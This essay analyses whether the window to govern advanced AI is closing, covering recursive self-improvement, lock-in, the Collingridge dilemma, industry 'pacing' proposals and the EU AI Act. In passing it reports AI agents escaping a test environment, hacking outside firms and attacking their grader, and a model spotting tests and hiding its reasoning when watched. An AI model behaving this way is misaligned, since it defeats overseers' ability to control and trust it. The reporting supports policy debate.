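# Is the time to govern AI running out? The case for building oversight in before systems are finished

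## What the claim says

AI governance covers the laws, standards and company practices that guide how people build and use AI systems. When to act is a recurring question, and it has become more pressing because AI systems now do part of the work of building AI, including writing code, running experiments and checking results for the companies that make them. Some researchers, companies and commentators argue that time is short because people lose the chance to shape AI systems as those systems do more of this work. They conclude that developers have to build oversight in before they finish the systems.

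The governance window is the time in which people can still shape how developers build AI systems without unacceptable expense or disruption. The window can narrow for years without shutting as the expense and disruption grow, and two people who disagree about how much is acceptable will also disagree about whether it has shut.

Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), a newspaper opinion piece, argues that regulators need the power to act before greater autonomy becomes irreversible, because rules take time and models can change sharply from one release to the next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more cautious, warning only that the chance to set up effective rules may not last indefinitely. It covers frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability reached so far.

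### The terms

Oversight means people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. Most governance frameworks assume that people have this ability, according to the National Law Review article *When AI Runs Itself*.

Built-in oversight depends on choices that developers make while they design and train a system. Added oversight is placed on or around the system after training, such as a filter on its answers, a second program that watches its actions, or a rule that an employee must approve each change.

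An example from outside safety shows why the difference might matter. A library catalogue points readers to a book they can check. A language model composes its answer from statistical patterns across all its training text, so no separate sources remain for the answer to point to. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) argues that adding citations afterwards cannot restore what the design has lost. A developer would have to change the mechanism, for instance by confining the model to searching and summarising a fixed database that people can audit. The paper also concedes that people can dispute which limits are built into the design. The opacity of these systems may come from how they work, or from a decision not to invest in tools for looking inside them. If the second explanation is right, work after training could recover some of what the designers left out.

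In this debate, "architecture" means the design of an AI system and the process used to develop it, though engineers often use the word only for the layout of the neural network. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in 1999 that a technology's architecture is itself a form of regulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) takes up his point and adds that such design choices may escape legislators' scrutiny.

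Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build further successors. The process is full when no human takes part. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has described an end state in which each version of the company's model, Claude, could come from the one before it "without human involvement" (quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

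People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, which causes needless disputes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and in June 2026 the company said it had not reached that point. A more recent National Law Review article describes recursive self-improvement as having begun to emerge across the industry. The two accounts differ partly because of their dates and partly because of their definitions. Two people who define the term differently could agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started there.

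Lock-in, finally, is a state in which an earlier choice has become too costly or impossible to reverse.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the claim comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems do a growing share of the work of building AI.
2. As that share rises, people's influence over the design falls.
3. Early choices are hard to reverse.
4. Rules take longer to make than the time left.

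Therefore developers and lawmakers must build oversight in now.

The share of work AI does can be measured, but the premise about influence does not follow from any such measurement, although people often infer one from the other. Anthropic describes how its employees progress through different kinds of task. A junior employee carries out a task that someone else has specified. A more experienced one receives a goal and works out the method. The most senior decide which problems are worth working on at all. AI systems could take over everything below that top level while people continued to choose the direction, with each person directing far more work than before. AI would then do nearly all the work, but human influence over the design would hardly change.

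Influence would shift away from people if they could no longer check the work they had asked for. Anthropic points out that when Claude writes code faster than staff can review it, human review becomes the bottleneck of development. A company in a race has an obvious reason to speed up development, and the easiest way is to review less. Lines of code are therefore a poor measure of influence, and the premise should instead be stated in terms of who chooses the goals, who judges the results, and whether those people understand enough to choose otherwise.

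The premise that technologies become hard to reverse rests on several mechanisms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new technologies, stresses the groups that form around a technology and gain an interest in keeping it going. Large scale also makes reversal harder, as does competition when rivals put all their effort into improving one path and stop exploring others. Frontier AI fits this account only in part. Its data centres are large, expensive and specialised, but a company can retrain a model much sooner than an electricity utility can replace a reactor. AI does look unusually hard to reverse for a different reason, which is that software is easy to copy and nobody can recall every copy.

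Scholars of regulation call the last premise the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* defines it as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* says that regulatory processes take years, while the technologies they address transform in months.

But the premise compares two durations, and only one of them is observable. We can measure how long a law took to pass, but the "time left" needs an end point, and the people most worried about it say they cannot locate one. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett finds no clear points of no return and thinks that people may recognise a threshold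 only after they have crossed it. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which may be years before any visible milestone, such as the deployment of a superhuman system. This makes the claim more urgent if true, but also very hard to test.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that oversight should be built in. The argument also requires the premise that oversight added later would not work well enough.

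### Half of a dilemma

Most of this reasoning is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out its core in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, as a tension between knowledge and control, in which the conditions that favour one tend to be absent when the other is present.

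The claim about AI uses only the control half: late intervention is expensive and may be impossible, so people should intervene early. It leaves out the knowledge half, as none of the four premises states that anyone now knows which harms to guard against, or which form of oversight would still work on systems that do not yet exist. Scholars of AI governance do present both halves. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), for example, describes early action as easy but uncertain, and delay as clearer but more costly. The compressed version in opinion pages tends to omit the uncertainty.

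This omission should trouble advocates of early action, because if early choices are hard to reverse, so are early choices about oversight. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues that the window for governing AI is narrowing rapidly, but it also warns that the European Union's AI Act may be premature and may fix institutions on a course that does not match how AI evolves.

Barnett's more modest version avoids much of this difficulty. He wants governments to keep the capacity to restrain AI development in case they later judge the risk unacceptable. They can keep that capacity without knowing today exactly what the danger will be. Writing a law that prescribes a particular design for every frontier model requires much more knowledge, so the dilemma applies fully to such a law.

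*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge himself did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable. His remedy went beyond acting sooner. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about mistakes. He preferred decisions with a low "control cost", his term for the expense of applying a remedy if a decision turns out wrong. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to avoid choices they could not make in small steps. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) similarly suggests resolving the dilemma either with rules flexible enough to follow what people learn or with earlier and better attempts to predict the futures a technology might bring.

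Measured against Collingridge's advice, "build it in" is ambiguous. A safeguard deep in the training process is attractive because it is hard to remove, but that becomes a problem if it turns out to be the wrong safeguard. The reading closest to Collingridge would have developers build in the means of later correction, such as the ability to inspect, halt and retrain a system, and leave as much of the rest as possible open to change.

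### Three windows

"The window" is also ambiguous. It could refer to at least three things, and each can close while the others stay open.

The technical window is open as long as someone can still change the system. It can stay open for a long time if a company keeps the model on its own computers, where it can retrain or withdraw it. The window closes abruptly when copies spread beyond anyone's control. Suppose a company releases a powerful model with open weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. People at the company made every decision, and the national parliament may be eager to legislate, but no law will now reach every copy. Barnett thinks the trouble starts before release, because ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on many chips, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted them all.

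The organisational window is open as long as people make the decisions in development. A company could close it openly, by letting AI systems choose what to build next, or it could close without anyone intending it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system only through practice, and that the system takes over that practice. People might then keep their titles and their right of veto but lose the ability to use them well. The system could still be changed, and lawmakers could still order a change, but nobody inside the company could say with confidence which change to make.

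The political window depends on the will and capacity to make rules. That capacity includes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. This window could close while engineers still fully control their systems, for instance because the economy has come to depend on AI, companies lobby successfully, or the United States and China go to war and stop negotiating.

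Political chances to govern AI can return after they are lost, unlike control over published model weights. Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint and rates how reversible each one is. He judges five almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical, including continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. He rates three of his five political pathways as reversible and two as difficult to reverse. These are one analyst's judgements, and they concern restraint of AI development in particular, though he argues that slowing or steering it would need largely the same machinery as a halt. It is still plausible that political losses are easier to reverse than technical ones. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* even said that warnings from the heads of leading AI companies had just opened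 a window for regulation.

The windows do affect one another. Barnett expects limits on research to lose much of their force once AI systems do the research, because such limits work by tracking human researchers. The political will to govern AI could remain just as strong after that change, but with one less tool for acting on it.

### Three meanings of "finished"

The phrase "before systems are finished" has the same trouble, and here the ambiguity can make the claim true and false at once.

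A model is finished when its training ends. Each time developers reach this point, it is too late to train that model differently, but they will soon be able to make different choices for its successor.

"Finished" can also refer to the development loop, which is finished when it runs without people. Anthropic calls this "closing the loop" and dates it "20XX?" on its timeline. The loop may never close. In one future the company describes, AI does most of the development work while people still set research directions and judge results.

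The word can also refer to the industry, once its designs and habits have settled. Qadri and colleagues describe how large technical systems start out malleable and harden into infrastructure whose assumptions nobody notices any more. They think the defaults of generative AI have not yet hardened and are still choices, even if no one has explicitly made them. This kind of settling happens at no particular date and doesn't require automation.

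Suppose lawmakers want every model that works on its successor to keep a readable record of each change it makes. A company completes a model in March without such a record, and it is too late to build one into that model. In June the company starts on its next model, which can include the record from the beginning, so in the sense of the closed loop nothing is finished and it is not too late. Now suppose that ten years later every developer, supplier and customer has arranged its work around models that keep no such record. People still direct every project, but adding the record has become ruinously expensive.

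Of these meanings, the end of training is the most natural reading of "finished". It usually gives the least reason for alarm, because there is another chance with the next model. The exception is a model so dangerous that its mere existence matters. If Barnett is right that no one can verifiably delete such a model, a single completed training run could close the technical window for good, even with people still in charge of the company and a law already in draft.

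## The case that the window is closing

Most people who warn that the window is closing describe a gradual change rather than a single disastrous training run. In their account, AI systems take over the work of building AI, and people lose track of what goes into each new system. One of the most detailed versions comes from inside the industry.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because adding data and computing power doesn't produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, or because chips and electricity run short. This would give governments the most time to adapt, but Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely because no ability they can measure has yet levelled off. In the second, AI does most of the development work under human direction,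 and they think Anthropic is probably heading there. In the third, AI systems design their own successors. People mostly check the work of an expanding "virtual lab" that the systems run, and the pace of progress depends on computing power and how quickly the systems find ways to use it better.

The worry about compounding faults applies to that last future. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. If such models build their successors, the faults could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

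Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models has 1.5 times as many serious faults as the generation that built it. After ten generations, there would be about 58 times as many. If the multiple were 0.8 instead, because each generation fixes more faults than it adds, only about a tenth would remain. Whether the multiple is above or below one therefore matters far more than how few faults models have today, and Favaro and Clark concede that people may fail to build the tools needed to find out. They also allow for a better outcome, in which the models are sound enough to solve problems that people could not, or wise enough to stop.

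### A brake prepared in advance

In June, Anthropic reached a fairly modest conclusion. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and said it expected to use that option if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

The practical reason to prepare early is that a pause could take a long time to arrange. One company could stop tomorrow, but that would mainly change which company is in front. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides, and each would need some way to check on the others. Arms-control arrangements of this kind took decades to build. Preparing early therefore makes sense even if nobody knows when the danger will arrive, as long as the preparation would take longer than the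 warning people get.

Employees of the leading AI companies made much the same case in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter had 1,224 signatures when the blogger thezvi reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. Senior executives also signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

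The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities may then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace deliberately. The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they do not ask for a stop or a pause.

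In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, analysts at a think tank called the Institute for Progress, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks. They are uncertain how serious the danger is but still recommend "low-regret" steps, meaning measures that would have little downside if the risks prove overblown. Someone who doubts that full automation is near can accept the letter's request as a similar precaution.

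By September Anthropic's chief executive wanted to slow AI development, as well as have a way to slow it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation. The second is that the OpenAI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. He thinks more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

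Amodei's plan starts with placing outside evaluators in each company, then moves to agreement among companies in democratic countries, and finally to agreement between governments, including authoritarian ones. Because passing laws takes time, he says, companies should set standards together in the meantime (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

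### How people would lose control

These arguments form a chain in which automation leads to shorter development cycles, then to less human review, less understanding, and fewer points at which people can intervene. Each step depends on an assumption that may be false.

For automation to matter, AI has to take over the work that sets the pace of progress. People still choose which problems to work on, and that choice may matter most. Anthropic argues, though, that big ideas, such as the Transformer design that all current frontier models use, arrive years apart. In between, it says, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is already good at that. If that is right, systems with no flair for research could still speed up most of the field's work. But if progress depends on the rare ideas, automation will produce many experiments and far less acceleration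 than the warning assumes.

The parts of the development cycle that AI cannot speed up limit how much shorter the cycle can become, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose a new model takes 100 days to develop, including 10 days of human review, and AI then does the other 90 days' work ten times faster. The cycle now takes 19 days, so development is about five times faster rather than ten. Human review takes up more than half of the cycle, up from a tenth.

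*Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) argues that AI remains governable only while delays give people time to respond, and compares it to a nuclear reactor. Splitting atoms release nearly all their neutrons at once, but under one per cent arrive seconds late. Engineers run the reactor so that the reaction cannot sustain itself without these late neutrons, which slows it to a speed people can manage. If the instant neutrons are ever enough to sustain the reaction by themselves, as in the standard account of Chernobyl's last second, it grows too fast for any operator or mechanical rod to control.

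In Pesce's account, AI development has its own delays. Training a model takes months, building a chip factory takes three to four years, and building its power supply takes longer. Companies add another delay when they require a person to approve a change. There is pressure to shorten all of these delays. Researchers are working on systems that improve while in use, without waiting for another training run, and a company that drops its approvals moves faster than a rival that keeps them. The Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports in *Anthropic* (2026) that Amodei has since used the same image, likening a waiting period between models to a reactor's control rod.

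The comparison holds up to a point, but physics fixes the share of late neutrons, whereas people decide many of AI's delays, which makes those delays easier to lose but also easier to lengthen. The delay from building chip factories also protects people less if AI can find large improvements that work on existing chips. A shorter cycle is a problem for governance only if institutions stay slow. The European Union's AI Act took over three years to pass, and the Centre for Future Generations fears that AI-driven research could make such rules obsolete within months of taking effect. Pesce doubts that any legislature can keep up and would rather rely on insurers, who can change their prices much faster than parliaments change laws.

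The 19-day cycle shows how tempting it could become to review less. A company could instead accept the delay, hire more reviewers, or hand the reviewing to AI. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code. AI review reduces oversight only if the reviewing system misses the same things as the system that wrote the code, which is plausible when both are versions of one model.

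This link holds if competition is stronger than caution, and the evidence on that is mixed. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Yet in 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Companies do sometimes choose to wait, but nobody has shown that they would wait for long with a rival close behind.

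If the World Economic Forum is right that people stay competent only through practice, less review would lead to less understanding. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is one anecdote, and the company chose which quotations to print, but it describes the problem well. Finished models are also becoming harder to test. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell that it was being tested around half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Amodei thinks researchers could reverse this trend because they can learn so much from current models about what goes wrong, and he sees this work as the purpose of the extra time.

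Pesce offers a reason for optimism. He argues that a system can grow more capable without choosing its own goals if it improves against a test it cannot alter or cheat, such as a small program that checks mathematical proofs. A system that can cheat the test, in his account, builds each step on earlier mistakes and stalls. But developers test for ability and safety separately. Many tests of ability in mathematics and programming are hard to cheat, while no one has a comparable proof that a model is safe. A system could therefore cheat on safety tests and still make real progress in mathematics and code without stalling.

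The last link is people's ability to step in, which they can now do when they choose a goal, approve a change, interpret a result or decide on a release. If AI takes over most of these tasks, people will be left with blunter tools, such as shutting down a whole project or withholding computing power, and will have to know when to use them. In its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, expects self-improvement to come through many small gains rather than one breakthrough, and finds no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring or a pause. It wants to agree on such thresholds with developers and governments before people start to lose meaningful control. According to thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to receive reports on how much of the development loop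 companies have automated.

The argument fails at this last step if the occasions that remain are the important ones. In Anthropic's middle future people still set the direction, and that may be enough. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance that all five hold would be about one in three. But competition drives several of them at once, so they are not independent, and the true figure could be quite different. Even someone who doubts the conclusion can think it likely enough to prepare for.

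### What could become permanent

According to the lock-in argument, if people make mistakes now, they might not be able to correct them later, even with the help of more capable AI.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the long-range version of this case in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values, and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because their members die, quarrel and change their minds, but an AI system can be copied exactly, and its keepers can compare each copy with the original and repair any difference. The argument is about what would be feasible. For it to happen, someone would first need enough power that no rival could overturn the arrangement.

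The Centre for Future Generations describes a route to such power that is much easier to imagine. Governments and armies rely on large numbers of people, any of whom may refuse an order. A workforce of AI systems could be built with a single loyalty, and the think tank warns that this might make coups possible even in established democracies. The design of the systems would then have removed a safeguard that constitutions never had to mention, because it came from relying on people.

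In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that advanced AI could solve some of the problems it brings, but that people cannot leave all of them to it. Waiting for better AI to cure a disease means that more people die in the meantime, but the disease does not become harder to cure. An agreement to share power, however, is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will come out ahead, because a side that has already won has little reason to sign.

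Oversight is even harder to postpone. If people ask an AI system to design methods for checking AI systems, they need some reason to trust its answer, and oversight is meant to provide that reason. A capable system could help a great deal if people could check its proposals independently. So at least that much checking has to exist first, which requires less than building every safeguard now.

### Who gains from the warning

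Anthropic published its June warning while preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost a trillion dollars, as Nolan (2026) noted. It listed in November, and its shares rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei's second essay appeared, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes a range of readings of the September essay, the most cynical being that it was a marketing ploy ahead of the listing. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that a group that follows the industry found the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

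A more serious version of the objection is about the rules themselves. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points to an answer from the economist George Stigler, who held that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them. A slower pace that the leading companies set together would tend to keep them in the lead. Amodei wants an exemption from competition law so that they can agree on limits, and he says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* made a similar complaint about countries, calling the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

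This justifies caution about the remedy more than it justifies rejecting the diagnosis, because a company can profit from saying something true. Amodei's two reasons differ in how much independent evidence supports them. His claim that AI has sped up its own development rests largely on what the companies report about themselves. For the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, he can cite an investigation by METR, an outside evaluator.

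Some people with no shares to sell also agree with the warning. The sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety wrote in a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026), an essay by a writer who had earlier grown sceptical of AI, urges voters to take power away from the companies at once. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely. If the warning were only salesmanship, it would be odd for so many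 critics of the company to find it too mild. They could all be wrong, though, and some may have been persuaded by the companies' own figures.

### Earlier warnings

People have also been saying for years that the window is closing. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers did not pause, and they went on to build far more capable models. More than three years later, governments can still pass laws about those models, so anyone who took the letter to mean that the chance would soon be gone was mistaken.

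Other warnings from that year are harder to judge. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, said that on the current approach "we will eventually lose control", a line that the campaign group PauseAI quoted on a flyer. He gave no date, so nothing that has happened since could refute him. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the GPT-4 period, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did roughly that in 2026, alone and for a few weeks, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking.

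The Centre for Future Generations made more specific claims in 2025, and they have held up fairly well. It expected AI to play a growing part in AI research, which the companies now say is happening. It also suggested that countries might cooperate only after serious incidents. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, the White House announced steps towards an incident hotline with China. The timing fits the prediction but does not show that the break-ins led to the announcement. The think tank's headline claim, that the window was "rapidly narrowing", is much harder to test. Since then, companies have taken on more investors who stand to gain from speed, but lawmakers and even company heads have become more willing to act.

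Amodei thinks the early calls for a pause came too soon. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. This is persuasive about research on the models themselves, but less so about developing the means to pause, because working out how rival developers could check on one another, or who would decide when a pause ends, did not require a more capable model. "Pacing the Frontier", written more than three years after the first letter, says the world still lacks the tools to do this.

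## The case for waiting until the dangers are clearer

Amodei thinks the pause campaigners of 2023 moved too soon, and for a time he thought binding safety rules would be premature too. He explains why in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic believed that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or misbehave on its own in ways that threatened many lives. But nobody could say exactly what form these dangers would take, how best to test for them, or which safeguards would work. Amodei saw a high risk that detailed legislation written then would create pointless paperwork and miss the dangers that mattered most.

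Amodei's best evidence is Anthropic's experience with its own rules. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it must do as its models become more capable. Amodei says that with a rigid list of requirements for future models, items that hardly matter can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He offers no data for the 95 per cent, but he says the company has run into the problem several times. Anthropic wrote these rules for itself, with full access to its models and the people who build them. Lawmakers would have had less information, and a statute is much harder to rewrite than a company policy.

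Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws that would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Lawmakers could later use this evidence to write narrower rules. The company backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The case for waiting is much weaker without such requirements, because a government that collects no evidence may know little more in five years than it knows now.

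By June 2026 Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI could do to computer security, including in banks and power grids. Anthropic now wants a qualified outside body to test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only because of these four dangers, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Amodei compares this to how the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He still wants to wait before adopting stricter measures, which he would keep for AI that is more like nuclear material than an aeroplane.

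Amodei changed his position when the evidence changed, as anyone arguing honestly for waiting must. But he also worries that policymakers' first steps are at least a year behind the technology, and he says Congress can take several years to act. If a government waits for clear evidence and then needs three years to pass a law, the public goes unprotected for three years after the danger is clear.

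### Rules that miss their target

Some early state rules look badly aimed. Legislators in Utah and Washington want AI companion apps to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, objects that nobody knows whether the reminders work, and that people may learn to ignore them along with notices that matter. Many such state laws also provide too little money or too few procedures for finding out whether they work, and lack a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A state could therefore keep a useless rule for years without knowing it.

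Even useful rules can outlast the reasons for them. Amodei's example is medicine, where a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the approval process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. If AI produces much better candidates, that assumption will be wrong, but the timetable will stay the same until somebody changes it. He wants agencies to decide now what they would need to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments, so they can switch quickly once the simulations are good enough.

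A sunset clause weakens the argument for delay. A rule that expires after three years commits a state to much less than a permanent one, so legislators need less certainty before they pass it. But good rules expire too, and a legislature that is too slow to write a law on time may also fail to renew it before it lapses.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how a large law drafted early can leave out systems that later become important. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by their use. A program that ranked job applicants counted as high-risk, while a spam filter did not. This works well enough for a program with one purpose, but a large language model can do either job and thousands of others. The draft had no specific rules for such general-purpose models.

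The European Parliament and the member states added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act during the negotiations. Under the final text, which came into force in August 2024, developers must document how they train and test these models. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new law. These duties have applied since August 2025.

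The older part of the Act has had more trouble. Its high-risk duties, which include designing systems so that people can oversee them, were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already had their own safety rules. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready in time. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Unless the dates change again, duties that the Commission first drafted in 2021 will start to apply more than six years later.

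This is a good example for anyone who favours waiting. The Commission concentrated on sorting uses and overlooked the technology that soon dominated the field. Legislators wrote the rules for general-purpose models later, when they knew more, and those rules took effect first.

But the same history also supports starting early. Legislators could respond to ChatGPT because they already had a bill in front of them. A bill begun after ChatGPT and passed at the same speed as the Act would have become law in 2026 at the earliest. The Centre for Future Generations expected the Act to be difficult to amend, but the Digital Omnibus suggests that this was too pessimistic. It granted extra time and also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The mistakes in the 2021 draft caused years of delay, but they did not become permanent.

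### Weak and strong recursion

A rule can also achieve its aim and still do too much harm elsewhere. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, worries that rules against recursive self-improvement will do this. His essay "Iron Makes Iron", published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026, responds to alarm about a study by the evaluator METR. The study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence.

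Ball distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is important for making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new lines, and programmers use software to write software. Recursion is strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened. He doesn't think humans do it either, because each generation passes on its knowledge but does not design better brains for its children.

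Ball sees plenty of evidence that AI companies have weak recursion and almost none that they have the strong kind. He suspects human researchers still specify most of the tasks AI systems carry out, following goals set by managers and executives. He also points to the enormous growth in the computing power companies use to run their models rather than train them. On this view, progress still depends on how much money the companies can raise.

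He would regulate strong recursion firmly, with laws around the world to ensure that people control the development of AI "not just in name but in actual fact". Weak recursion can also create danger, so he would require the largest companies to let outside evaluators work inside their development teams, report worrying incidents even when no harm resulted, maintain strict cybersecurity, and undergo audits of whether they follow their own safety practices.

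But Ball fears that lawmakers will go further and treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect, or block progress in fields such as biomedicine. A law that forbade companies to use a model in developing its successor would rule out reckless automation, but it could also rule out the AI monitors that watch other AI systems for misbehaviour, and much of the research into how models work. Ball says every frontier company's safety strategy relies on uses like these. A broad ban could therefore remove some of the oversight its supporters wanted.

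Ball's distinction is useful for deciding what to ban, but it doesn't separate safe development from dangerous development. By his own account, weak recursion could soon produce faster progress than anyone has seen and significantly raise the risks in areas such as cryptography and chemical design. A company could build a dangerous model through weak recursion while people set every goal. It also isn't obvious where weak recursion ends. If AI systems propose all the research goals and a manager approves each one within a minute, people are only nominally in control. Ball would object to that arrangement as well, but a law would have to define it, and someone inside the company would have to notice it. The evaluators would therefore need to be there before any company went beyond weak recursion.

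Ball's employer, OpenAI, has an obvious interest in being free to use AI in its research, although the duties he supports would bind it too. He was warier of regulation before he joined OpenAI. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, he opposed any safety standards for frontier models at that time because he doubted that officials could design them well and thought the standards would probably make companies' practices worse. He expected advanced AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people would want from them.

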